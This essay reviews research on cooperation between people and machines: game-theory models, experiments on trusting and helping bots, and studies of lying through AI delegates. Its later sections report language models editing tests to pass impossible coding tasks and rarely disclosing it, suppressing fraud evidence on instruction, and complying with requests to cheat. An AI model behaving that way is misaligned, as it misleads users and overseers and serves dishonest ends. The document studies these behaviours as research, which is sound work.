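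If players know nothing about one another and copy whoever does best, offers and demands both sink towards zero. The artificial agents try to reverse this in two ways. As responders, they are more likely to accept generous offers, with probability

f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(θ(k − p))).

The machines accept an offer of k half the time, and θ sets how sharply they switch from rejecting to accepting. As proposers, they estimate the smallest share each person will accept and offer that, so people who demand more get more.

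Suppose that a tenth of encounters are with machines, k is 0.25, and θ is 100. Depending on where people start, social learning can lead to three different outcomes:

- People offer and demand about 0.27. This is the result the designers want.
- Offers and demands stay at zero, as they would without machines.
- People offer about 0.29 but demand 0.5. They reject one another's offers and can make deals only with machines.

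Cimpeanu and Stewart call the last outcome an unintended consequence. Nine in ten encounters then produce nothing, which makes it far worse in total than the selfish outcome, where people at least agree on a division. A substantial share of the starting points in their simulations led to this unintended outcome.

People's demands rise in small steps. Once demands are higher than offers, people already reject one another's offers, so anyone who demands still more loses nothing in those encounters and gets a larger share from the machines. That person does slightly better than the rest, and others copy them, until demands reach the maximum of one half.

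The selfish outcome is hard to escape for a different reason. When everyone accepts anything, a person who offers slightly more gives money away in every deal with another person, and machines that barely distinguish between tiny offers return almost none of it. With a gentler switch, θ = 10, machines are certain to disrupt this outcome only if they account for about 62% of encounters. But when machines are in a tenth of encounters, the desired outcome exists only if the switch is much sharper than that.

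Designers can avoid the unintended outcome by setting k at 0.5. People who want a deal with the machines then have to offer about half, which is also enough to satisfy other people's demands. The selfish outcome remains possible. A designer who sets k at 0.25 for a modest improvement therefore risks a worse result than one who requires an equal split.

### When it pays a machine to admit what it is

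So far the machines have passed for people. Cimpeanu and Stewart define a machine's honesty, β, as the probability that a person knows the partner is artificial. At β = 0 the machine always hides that it is artificial, and at β = 1 it always reveals it. β covers only this fact, so a machine with β = 1 could still lie about everything else.

People may change how much they offer and demand when a machine reveals that it is artificial. Disclosure may also help the machine estimate their demands, for instance because people tell it more about what they want. The machine's payoff is linear in β, so the best policy towards a given person is always full disclosure or none.

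In one example, people offer and demand 0.4, and a machine with θ = 10 and k = 0.25 predicts their demands well enough to get a deal 80% of the time as proposer. If it hides, its expected payoff is about 0.33 as responder and 0.48 as proposer, or 0.81 in total. If disclosure makes people offer and demand 10% more, and raises the machine's success rate as proposer to 82%, the total rises to about 0.84 and the machine does better to disclose. If people instead offer 10% less and still demand 10% more, the total is only 0.73 and the machine does better to hide.

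Whether disclosure benefits a machine depends on the machine's skill as well as on people's attitudes. If disclosure makes people both offer and demand 10% less, and removes a tenth of the machine's errors, it benefits the machine only when the machine's original success rate is below about 29%. A clumsy machine gains more from being told what people want, because a skilled one already has that information. Improving a clumsy machine could therefore turn it from honest to deceptive without any change in its goal.

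Cimpeanu and Stewart also studied a repeated donation game in which people stay with a partner only if they receive a large enough share of the joint payoff. Acceptable strategies were rare. When the benefit of helping was 1.5 times the cost and people insisted on 40% of the joint payoff, only about 0.01% of randomly chosen strategies qualified. Disclosure generally made acceptable strategies even rarer, unless people became more tolerant of machines or cooperation became more productive.

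A machine might sometimes make people fairer by pretending to be human, which is a problem for anyone who wants machines to improve society honestly. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts honesty first by requiring disclosure that they are machines, even though some will work less well as a result.

### Machines that set an example

The simplest machine just cooperates, so that others might copy it. Si, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, using a game where two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + r and the cooperator loses r, so a larger r means a stronger temptation to defect. Bots made up as much as half of the population. Each bot cooperated 90% of the time, except in one version where nine in ten bots always cooperated.

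The bots increased cooperation when players paid little attention to payoffs and copied others almost at random, because players then tended to adopt whatever behavior was common, and the bots made cooperation common. When players reliably copied whoever did best and everyone could meet everyone, defection took over despite the bots. A bot that helps everybody earns less than those who exploit it, so players who copy the highest earners have no reason to copy the bot.

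The bots could also do harm. On a grid where players dealt only with their eight neighbours, cooperators could survive without bots by forming clusters, as long as r was below about 0.13. Adding bots broke up this cooperation because defectors could exploit the bots. With a stronger temptation, bots helped slightly, but ordinary players cooperated less than 10% of the time even when half the population were bots.

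The bots worked better when each one chose at random in each round, with a 90% chance of cooperating. Defecting in the other 10% of rounds sometimes gave a bot a very high payoff, and players who saw this copied its whole strategy, including the 90% chance of cooperating. Si and colleagues conclude that some randomness can make a bot more effective. But these bots attract followers by cheating profitably, and real people who noticed that might copy only the cheating.

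### Machines that punish

In *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022), the bots also cooperate with everyone, but they punish partners who defect. Each punishment reduces the bot's payoff by 0.1 and the defector's by 0.3. Ordinary players can cooperate or defect, with or without punishing, and some defectors punish cooperators.

The bots keep paying for punishment even though cooperators who never punish save the 0.1. Leaving aside the defectors who punish, cooperation pays better than defection when

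0.3 × share of players who punish > r.

At r = 0.1, a third of the players must punish, and at r = 0.2, two thirds must. The bots need not make up that whole share, because ordinary players may copy them and start punishing too. Shen and colleagues find that with enough bots, players who cooperate and punish take over the population, and that a higher r requires more bots. Fewer bots are needed, or the same number can overcome a stronger temptation, if people tend to copy the majority or if designers place the bots where they have the most connections.

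This suggests that a machine is better suited to the interrogator's job than a volunteer, since it won't quit when others do better. But the bots in this model have perfect information about who defected, so they would be useless against the hidden cheats in Sarkadi and colleagues' simulations.

### Insisting on fairness or offering it

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares machines that treat others fairly with machines that demand fair treatment. It uses the ultimatum game with separate populations of 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who never swap roles, like employers and job applicants. Proposers offer either half or a tenth. Receivers either insist on half or accept any offer.

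Machines that always offer half achieve little when people closely copy the most successful strategy. Receivers who would accept a tenth still get half from these machines, so they gain nothing by insisting on more than a tenth. Human proposers can therefore keep making low offers.

Machines that reject low offers work better. A proposer keeps 0.9 from an accepted low offer and 0.5 from a fair one. If half of the receivers reject low offers, a low offer earns the proposer 0.45 on average, less than a fair one. In the simulations, making both populations fair took about 58 such machines alongside the 100 human receivers when the tendency to copy success was strongest, and just one when people copied almost at random.

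The most efficient machine was a proposer that offers half to receivers who insist on it and a tenth to everyone else. About 8 of these had the same effect as 58 strict receivers. They make it profitable for people to insist on fair offers, and once enough people do, human proposers have to make fair offers too. This fits Pires and Santos's finding that selective machines do better than generous ones, although here the machine rewards people for being demanding rather than for helping.

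The selective machines need to know in advance what each receiver will accept, and Song and colleagues assume that they always do. With these machines, both populations became fair in about 50% of the tested combinations of payoffs, machine numbers and copying strength, compared with about 88% for machines with unconditional strategies. These figures are not quite comparable, because the simulations with unconditional machines could include up to 100 of them on each side, while those with selective machines had them only among the proposers.

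A machine that pays accommodating people less until they learn to complain is also troubling. An employer using it would at first save money by underpaying the people the policy is supposed to help. In the model, the lower pay is a temporary incentive, but people who cannot afford to reject a bad offer might never reach the fair outcome.

### Who would pay for honest machines

In Si and colleagues' simulations, bots that simply cooperated had the lowest average payoff, below cooperative players and well below defectors, while everyone else got the benefits. A company that built and ran such a bot would be paying for a public good, and its competitors would gain as much from it as its own customers.

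An owner loses much less with a discriminating machine. In a society of refusers judged by image scoring, the machine helps almost nobody at first, so its owner loses almost nothing. It helps more only as people begin to deserve it, and by then people are helping the machine too. If b = 3, c = 1 and everybody cooperates, the machine receives 3 for every 1 it gives up, so an owner who can use that help, such as a trading firm, gains 2 on each exchange.

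However, the owner could make 3 by no longer helping. In Pires and Santos's cooperative populations, most players help everyone, including machines with a bad record. The more generous the machine has made people, the more its owner can gain by replacing it with a selfish one. The model avoids this temptation by fixing the machine's strategy, but in a market an owner can change the strategy with a software update.

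A large platform has a better reason than a small trader to keep its machines honest, because it collects a commission on all the trade they make possible and the trader does not. If the commission is 10% of the net benefit of 2 from each act of help, the platform earns 0.2 whenever anyone helps anyone. Its machines then pay for themselves if each act of help they perform brings about five more, even with no other benefit to the platform. Governments and charities could also run honest machines, at the expense of taxpayers or donors.

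Machines that increase cooperation may still not be worth building. Song and colleagues note that their model leaves out the cost of developing and maintaining the machines, which could outweigh the gain in fairness. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) describes bots that alter the payoffs of cooperators and defectors alike without playing the game themselves. When players had fixed neighbours, more bots led to more cooperation but a lower total payoff. The bots made no significant difference to behaviour when everyone could meet everyone.

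### When other owners deploy selfish machines

Nobody can stop other owners from deploying machines that take help and give none. Suppose again that 40% of a person's encounters are with machines, b = 3 and c = 1. If all the machines discriminate perfectly, a person gains by helping, no matter what other people do. If half of the machines are selfish, the honest ones provide an expected benefit of only 0.6, which is less than the cost of 1. More than 22% of people must then discriminate with perfect judgment to make up the difference, which may be impossible under private assessment.

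The selfish machines also do better than the honest ones, because they receive the same help without giving any. Owners who copy the most profitable design would therefore switch from honest machines to selfish ones, just as players in the basic donation game stop helping. Even if a machine is built to be honest, the people who choose which machines to run still face the same problem.

People's reactions could make this worse. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair person. The experiments did not test a fair algorithm for comparison, so contact with any machine might have had the same effect. If unfairness was the cause, selfish machines would weaken the human punishment that honest machines are meant to support. People may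 also not give honest machines full credit for their conduct, since *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* finds that people help less when they know there are bots in their network.

One defence is for honest machines to refuse to help selfish machines, as they do with selfish people. This denies selfish owners part of their income, but only if honest machines can recognise which machine they are dealing with. Otherwise, an owner can rename a machine with a bad record and start again. Honest machines also protect people only in encounters they take part in, so selfish machines could still easily exploit people who always help.

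A platform could go further and admit only machines that follow an approved policy. Owners would then no longer gain by switching to a selfish design, as long as the platform can tell whether they are running the approved program. The platform would need to inspect machines and penalize owners who cheat.

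## Whether people extend reputation to machines

Reputation gives people a reason to help a recipient only if others care how that recipient is treated. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, someone who refuses to help a person saves 1 but loses 3 if the next donor finds out and refuses in turn. If the next donor doesn't mind how people treat machines, someone who refuses to help a machine saves 1 and loses nothing. If 40% of people's encounters were with machines, reputation would then not affect 40% of their choices about helping.

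Advocates of reputation have to address this problem, while advocates of fines can mostly ignore it, because a fine costs the same whatever the public thinks of the victim. The problem also matters to designers of honest machines, since the players in Pires and Santos's model judge a machine by its actions alone and help one with a good reputation just as they would help a person.

### Giving less to machines that reward giving

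*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports two experiments that Ashley Harrell and Margaret Traeger ran online in 2024. In the first, 2,192 people played in closed chains of four, each with two people and two bots. In every round, each member could give up to 10 tokens to the next member, and each token doubled in value when given. Before giving, members saw how much their recipient had just given to somebody else. Whoever would give to them could also see their gift.

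About half of the participants knew which members were bots, while the rest believed that all four were people. Those who knew gave 0.54 fewer tokens per round than the rest, after allowing for what the recipient had given. They gave about 0.7 fewer tokens when the recipient was a bot, but about as much as the rest when the recipient was the other person.

Each bot gave its recipient exactly as many tokens as that recipient had given, thus rewarding generosity and punishing selfishness. Harrell and Traeger chose these bots because earlier work, including Pires and Santos's simulations, suggested that they do the most to keep people generous. If people give less even among these bots, they would probably give less still among bots that ignored their conduct.

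The 0.54 also leaves out the effect on later gifts. When a recipient had given one token less, people gave them 0.38 tokens less and bots gave them a full token less. Giving less to a bot could therefore reduce gifts further along the chain.

People who knew about the bots cared as much about their own reputation as people who did not, even when a bot would decide how much to give them. But they were less likely to think that their recipient deserved help. Controlling for that belief reduced the gap in giving to known bots from 0.73 tokens to 0.38.

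### How much credit people get for helping a machine

The second experiment separated giving in private from giving under observation. Each of 1,985 people decided 16 times whether to keep a token or give it away, always with new partners and always knowing who was a bot. In four decisions, nobody would learn what they chose. In another four, an observer would learn their choice before deciding whether to give them a token. In the remaining eight, the participant was the observer.

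Harrell and Traeger report private and observed giving as odds ratios. These imply that a participant of typical generosity had about a 57% chance of giving to a person in private and a 15% chance of giving to a bot. Under observation, the chances were about 81% and 47%. Observation thus made giving to bots much more likely, though still far less likely than giving to people. Whether the observer was a person or a bot made no difference.

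The table shows how often participants gave a token to someone whose earlier choice they knew.

| Who would receive the token | Had helped a person | Had helped a bot | Had refused a person | Had refused a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 68% | 63% | 16% | 22% |
| A bot | 43% | 43% | 12% | 11% |

Human observers were 52 percentage points more likely to give a token to people who had helped a person than to people who had refused to. Giving a token takes 1 from the giver and is worth 2 to the recipient, so the reputation from helping a person brought in 1.04 on average, about as much as the helper gave up. Helping a bot raised the chance of receiving a token by 41 points, worth 0.82, which is less than the helper gave up. A bot that helped gained about 0.63 from its reputation.

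That means people got about a fifth less credit for helping a bot, which matters most when the gain from helping is small. If tokens had tripled in value and everyone had behaved the same way, helping a bot would have returned 1.23, more than it cost.

### Machines as judges and as victims

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues had already found a similar discount in a game where the reward for good conduct is trust. A helper can split some money equally with a beneficiary who has none. If the helper keeps it all, a punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send them. The amount sent triples, and the recipient chooses how much to return. In the main experiment,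 with 3,761 participants, bots could take any role except trustor.

When the beneficiary was a person, 86% of people shared, compared with 59% when it was a bot. Trustors sent 68% of their money to people who had shared with a person and 14% to people who had refused, a gap of 54 points. When the beneficiary was a bot, the figures were 63% and 27%, a gap of 36 points. The gap was smaller mostly because trustors were more lenient towards people who had refused a bot. Punishers were also more lenient towards them, penalising 27% of those who refused a bot and 48% of those who refused a person. Punishing on a bot's behalf earned the punisher 5 points of trust, compared with 21 for punishing on a person's behalf.

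It mattered less whether a bot or a person filled the other roles. Bots that shared with a person gained 45 points of trust, somewhat less than people who shared. Punishers penalised selfish bots about as often as selfish people, and bots that punished gained about as much trust as human punishers. People also cared as much about what bots saw as about what human observers saw. Together, these results suggest that people accept machines as judges and wrongdoers more readily than as victims.

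In both experiments, people gave nearly full credit for helping a machine and partly excused refusing to help one. This is a little like how refusals to help someone with a bad reputation are judged under simple standing. But the machine has done nothing to deserve a bad reputation, so its owner cannot repair that reputation by making the machine behave better.

### Learning to choose reliable machines

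The bots in these experiments could not talk. Two later experiments used language models, and each team included one of Makovi's co-authors. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 975 people in a game that also involves honesty, because players make promises. A selector has 10 points and can keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. The investment triples to 30, and the chosen candidate decides how much to return. Before choosing, the selector can ask both candidates a question, such as how much they would give back.

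Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. In the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people returned 11.4. Bots also kept their promises more closely. But when selectors were not told which candidates were bots, they chose people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. They expected similar returns from both, because they credited people with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the people's broken promises.

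Labels changed this in a second experiment. In the first two rounds, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. They had learned to believe the bots' promises and discount people's. The pattern held when the researchers extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. Selectors in unlabelled groups increasingly kept their points instead of investing them.

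These results look more favourable to machines than those of a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others, which Yasseri and colleagues describe. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when their partners learned that they were playing with bots. Similarly, Petrova's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people showed less trust and cooperation when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

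This contrast probably arises because choosing a reliable machine benefits the chooser, whereas cooperating with one means giving something up. A buyer can prefer a software seller that describes its goods accurately without thinking that the seller deserves anything. Reputation can therefore give the owner of a selling machine a reason to keep it honest, even if the same buyers would cheat a machine when they could.

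People do not automatically cooperate with a reliable machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with other students or with GPT-4 agents. They had a new partner in each round and exchanged messages before playing it. When students knew whether their partner was a machine, they cooperated less with selfish agents than with people. They also cooperated less with agents told to maximise the joint result, although these agents always kept their promises. Only "fair" agents, which weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own, got as much cooperation as people did.

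Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did. This is weak evidence that a little dishonesty helps, because the researchers varied the agents' whole persona and not just the rate of broken promises. People may have been responding to something else, such as the agents' readiness to stop cooperating with those who exploited them.

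### Undeserving, or unsure of the norm

People may treat machines worse than they treat people because they think machines don't deserve help, or because they don't know whether others expect them to help. The remedy depends on the reason. Telling people that most others approve of helping machines could correct a mistaken belief about what others expect, but it would do little to persuade someone who sees no point in giving money to a program.

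Makovi and colleagues favour uncertainty about the norm as the explanation. In a further experiment, they asked 2,514 people how many others thought that helpers should share or that punishers should punish. People who guessed 10 points higher about sharing showed a gap in trust between helpers who shared and those who refused that was about 2.6 points wider. People underestimated the true level of approval in every version of the game. However, these guesses and all the other measured factors together explained less than 7% of the variation in the trust gap.

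Two further experiments tested the effect of telling trustors what others approved of. In the first, trustors from the main study returned about a year later and read that 93% of participants thought helpers should share. The trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 points to 55, but there was no clear change for people who shared with bots. The second experiment compared trustors who read that a majority approved with others who read nothing. People who shared with bots gained 46 points of trust from the first group and 37 from the second, but there was no clear difference for bots that shared. An increase of 9 points would close half of the 18-point gap in the main study.

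There are good reasons to doubt that it is so large. The 93% figure was true only of the version without bots, and barely half of those told that it described people sharing with bots believed it. The main analyses excluded everyone who disbelieved the message, so in the second experiment they compared believers with an unfiltered group. Believers may already have been more trusting of people who help bots. With the disbelievers included, the result was no longer statistically significant.

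*Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023) quotes Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the team, arguing that making people aware of shifting norms works better than making bots look human. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this emphasis on norms, since students' estimates of how many others cooperated were the measure most strongly linked to their own cooperation. But students gave these estimates after playing, and those who had defected may have assumed that others did the same.

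In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, people were far less willing to give to a bot than to a person even when nobody would know. Uncertainty about what others will reward does not easily explain that gap. The reasons helpers gave in Makovi's study also suggest that this uncertainty is not the whole explanation. When the beneficiary was a person, 47% mentioned principles such as morality, compared with 21% when it was a bot. The share who wanted to impress the trustor or attract more money fell only from 35% to 30%.

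A machine may seem undeserving simply because nobody benefits from what it receives. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested this with 1,198 people in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. Participants showed much more concern for a machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a human would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Their concern was weak when they heard nothing about where the money went. Harrell and Traeger did not tell their participants where the money went either. They argue that the missing beneficiary cannot explain the whole gap, because earlier studies found less generosity towards bots even when another person received the bots' earnings.

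On balance, the belief that machines are undeserving better explains why people give them less. Uncertainty about the norm may still partly explain how third parties judge people who refuse to give, since a trustor or punisher has to decide whether the refusal was wrong. The two are also hard to separate, because people partly learn from one another who deserves help.

If the lack of a human beneficiary explains much of the problem, these experiments overstate it for machines that act on someone's behalf. A shopping agent spends its owner's money, so a seller who overcharges the agent harms the owner. A marketplace could show the owner's name beside the agent's, which might protect the agent better than a message about social norms.

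### What simple bots and small stakes leave untested

Harrell and Traeger's bots appeared as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name, and Makovi's bots chose at random. Participants in Harrell and Traeger's experiments could earn a bonus of $1 to $4, and those in Makovi's main experiment made about $1 from the game. People may consider a machine's record more carefully when a bad choice could cost them a month's rent. Attitudes may also have changed since Makovi's team collected their main data in August 2019, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

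Harrell and Traeger did not let anyone in their chains choose partners. They suggest that in a larger network, people might protect their reputations by helping only other people and leave the bots to deal with one another. Members of each group could then be generous to one another while work that required both groups suffered.

Jiang's selectors could not follow any one candidate's record, so they learned only how people and bots behaved in general. Each candidate therefore had little reason to return more. With five human candidates, one who returned 5 points more would raise the group's average by only 1 point and would share the benefit with the other four. The human candidates did not compete by returning more, and in the second experiment they returned less as the game went on.

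The same weakness could affect machines. Jiang's bots had no instructions to make money, and selectors were right to trust them. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers running on the same model did have such instructions, and they sometimes passed off poor goods as good. If buyers come to believe that machines in general keep their word, the owner of a dishonest machine can profit from the good reputation that other machines have earned. Individual records might prevent this, but none of these experiments let people follow the record of a particular language-model agent that had an incentive to lie.

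## Whether people lie more to machines and through them

Giving nothing to a bot is ungenerous but deceives nobody. People can also lie to a machine, for example by exaggerating a loss to an insurer's chatbot, or lie through one, by having it write the exaggerated claim for them. Lying could be easier in the first case because nobody seems to be listening, and in the second because people don't have to state the lie themselves.

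### Reporting to a person or to a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) reports two experiments with 848 subjects in total. In the first, 468 people from the subject pool of two Zurich universities each tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and reported the results. They earned 2 Swiss francs, or about $2, for every toss they reported as a win. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had cheated, so liars risked no punishment.

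The researchers could still measure cheating in a group, because honest people win about half of their tosses. If a group reports winning a share p of its tosses, its members have misreported a share 2p − 1 of their losing tosses.

| How people reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with an experimenter | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with an experimenter | 55.9% | 11.8% |
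| Call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on the phone, but even on the form they passed up most of the money they could have gained by lying. An honest person would earn 10 francs on average, and someone who lied as much as possible would earn 20. Average earnings were about 10.8 francs on the phone and 12.3 on the form. An organisation that replaced the calls with a form would pay out about 1.6 francs more per person, but would still save money if each call cost more than that.

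In the recording, the experimenters asked for the results in their own voices, just as they did in the live calls. Hearing the recording made little difference, probably because nobody was on the line to form an opinion of the caller. Maréchal and colleagues think that people lie less to a person because they want to seem honest, and the pattern of cheating supports this. By luck alone, 5.5% of people would win eight or more tosses, but 8.4% of those reporting to a person and 20.9% of those reporting to a machine claimed to have done so. Claims of six or seven wins, which raise little suspicion, were about equally common in both groups.

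This concern for appearances was not a calculation about reputation. The experimenters knew everyone's name and paid them according to their reports, so a suspicious result left the same record in every condition. The conditions differed in whether a person was present when the subject reported the result.

Other studies disagree about human-like features. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that such features reduced unethical behaviour towards machines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than they did alone, even though it could not intervene. A recording from 2014 gave no such signal, but today's chatbots respond to what people tell them, so the Zurich result may not apply to all of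 them.

Studies also don't always find that people lie more to machines than to other people. Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer. But Rohden and Espartel's *Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior* again found more unethical behaviour towards AI, in a scenario where customers request compensation online.

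In the second Zurich experiment, people did one round of coin tosses and then chose whether to report a second round by phone or on the form. About half chose each. For every additional win they had claimed in the first round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could target audits at customers who avoid talking to a person. But choosing the form is a weak signal of dishonesty, because someone who claimed ten wins was only about 20 points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five, and many honest people prefer forms. Dishonest customers who learned about the policy could also avoid it by phoning.

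These experiments leave out the risk of getting caught. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds it to a similar task, in which people privately see a random number and earn more for reporting a higher one. A human or a machine may then check the report, and people caught lying are punished. When people knew how the checks worked, cheating did not differ significantly between the two kinds of auditor. This suggests that a machine can enforce honesty about as well as a person if the penalty is real and the rules are clear. The Zurich subjects faced no penalty, so concern about what the experimenter thought of them could affect them more.

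### Having a machine tell the lie

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies of lying through machines, with more than 8,000 participants, and published them in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises the results. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others used one of three ways to instruct a machine to report it.

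| Who reported, and on what instructions | People who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the person chose | About half |
| A machine, given a goal | 12–16% |

These figures count people, while the coin-toss figures count tosses, so the two sets are not comparable.

Participants who gave rules had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6" to cheat. Those who gave examples only had to choose the records of an earlier player who had cheated. Those who set a goal chose a point on a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and never had to mention a false number.

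Honesty fell by about 20 points when people handed the task to a machine but still had to state the lie explicitly. It fell by about another 60 points when they could leave the lie unstated and instead choose a point on a scale between accuracy and profit. The scale may explain part of that second drop, because it makes profit look like a legitimate aim and people tend to choose the middle of any scale. But between a third and a half of people cheated as much as they could, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

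Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the research, gives another explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. Lying damages people's self-image, and the damage may be smaller when they only nudge someone else towards the lie. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

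Human delegates can serve the same purpose. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose others to donate for them and tended to choose those who would donate the least. Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in their own words and found only some evidence that people intended to cheat more through a language model than through another person. There was a bigger difference in what the human and machine delegates did with the instructions.

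### Who carries out a dishonest request

Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to human agents and to language models. The humans could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Nearly all the humans and models followed honest instructions. When the writer asked for as much cheating as possible in the die-roll task, 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% of GPT-4's responses. In a second task, where people could underreport their income to pay less tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

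So if 100 people asked for maximum cheating on the die roll, human agents would carry out 42 of the requests and the model would carry out 93. Using the model would more than double the number of lies, even if people were no more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

The researchers also tested safeguards. Short reminders about honesty, which ChatGPT wrote from AI companies' ethics statements, had a negligible to moderate effect on the models. A specific ban in the user's own instructions, such as "You are not permitted to misreport income under any circumstances," worked best, but someone who wants to cheat will not add one. A company could insert the ban automatically, though it would have to anticipate every kind of lie.

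The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would follow a company's instructions to suppress evidence of fraud and violence, and mostly reported results out of ten runs. GPT-4.1 suppressed the evidence every time, while its successor GPT-5.2 always tried to warn other employees. Claude Sonnet 4 refused, Kimi K2 Thinking obeyed half the time, and Gemini 3 Pro obeyed nine times out of ten. Capable models can therefore refuse, but a client who wants an obedient one can still find it. The crime in this test is also much more serious than a false die roll, so a model that refuses here might still falsify an expense claim.

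Some models cheat without being asked to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five models received coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, for example by editing the test. When these three models cheated, they clearly explained the contradiction to the user only 27% of the time.

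*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar divide when agents worked in teams. The two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, regardless of how a teammate planted by the researchers behaved. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time alongside an honest teammate and 98% alongside a dishonest one. A person using a model that cheats can benefit from the cheating just by setting a target and not asking how the model reached it.

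### When delegating makes people contribute more

Delegation can also improve behaviour. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had groups of six play a game that represents problems such as climate change. Each player started with 40 units of money and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all.

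The target was reached by 8 of the 12 groups (67%) in which people played for themselves, 13 of the 15 (87%) in which they chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and 7 of the 8 (87.5%) in which they customised a program themselves. If delegation made no difference, chance would still give the delegating groups an advantage at least this large about one time in six, so the evidence for a benefit is only suggestive.

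The researchers think delegation works as a commitment. A player who sees others give nothing in the third round may stop contributing out of anger or fear of exploitation, and the group then fails, whereas a program carries on with the plan. In the customised version, 31% of the programs gave 2 in every round, another 41% gave more when the rest of the group gave too little, and only 8% never gave anything.

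Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a study by Celso de Melo and others in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly. People also behaved more fairly when they had no agent but had to decide in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the machine itself may not be essential to the effect.

Köbis's participants also committed themselves in advance when they wrote rules for the machine, but they became less honest. In the collective-risk game, commitment guards against players abandoning a plan to contribute. Six players who each give 2 in every round reach the target of 120 exactly and keep 20 each. If one gives nothing while the others stick to that plan, the group falls 20 short, and that player has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. A selfish player who expects the others to contribute should therefore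 plan to contribute too. In the die-roll task, the selfish plan is to lie, and committing to it in advance doesn't make it honest.

The game also measures cooperation rather than honesty, since a player whose program gives nothing has told no lie. Players also had no option to set a vague goal such as "maximise my profit". Anyone who chose a program that never contributes knew what they were choosing, so they could less easily deny responsibility for the result.

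The benefit may also disappear when people and machines play together. Groups that mixed people with programs taken from successful groups reached the target 69% of the time, about as often as people alone. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues modelled such groups in *The art of compensation* (2024) and found that when the risk of disaster is high, adaptive players contribute much less if the machines already contribute enough.

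### Who answers for a delegated lie

Delegating to a machine can make lying worthwhile even when others discover just as many lies. In the first section's example, a lie earns 10 and the liar expects to lose 9, so a dislike of lying worth 3 is enough to keep a person honest. If having a machine tell the lie removes that dislike, the person expects to gain 1 by lying.

Divided responsibility also reduces the expected loss. Let s be the share of the loss that falls on the person who gains from the lie. Honesty then pays when

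g ≤ q × s × (dv/(1 − d) + F).

If the person can put half the blame on the machine, s is 0.5 and the expected loss in the example falls from 9 to 4.5. Lying now leaves even someone with a conscience better off. If the person escapes all the blame, the expected loss is zero, however often others discover the lie.

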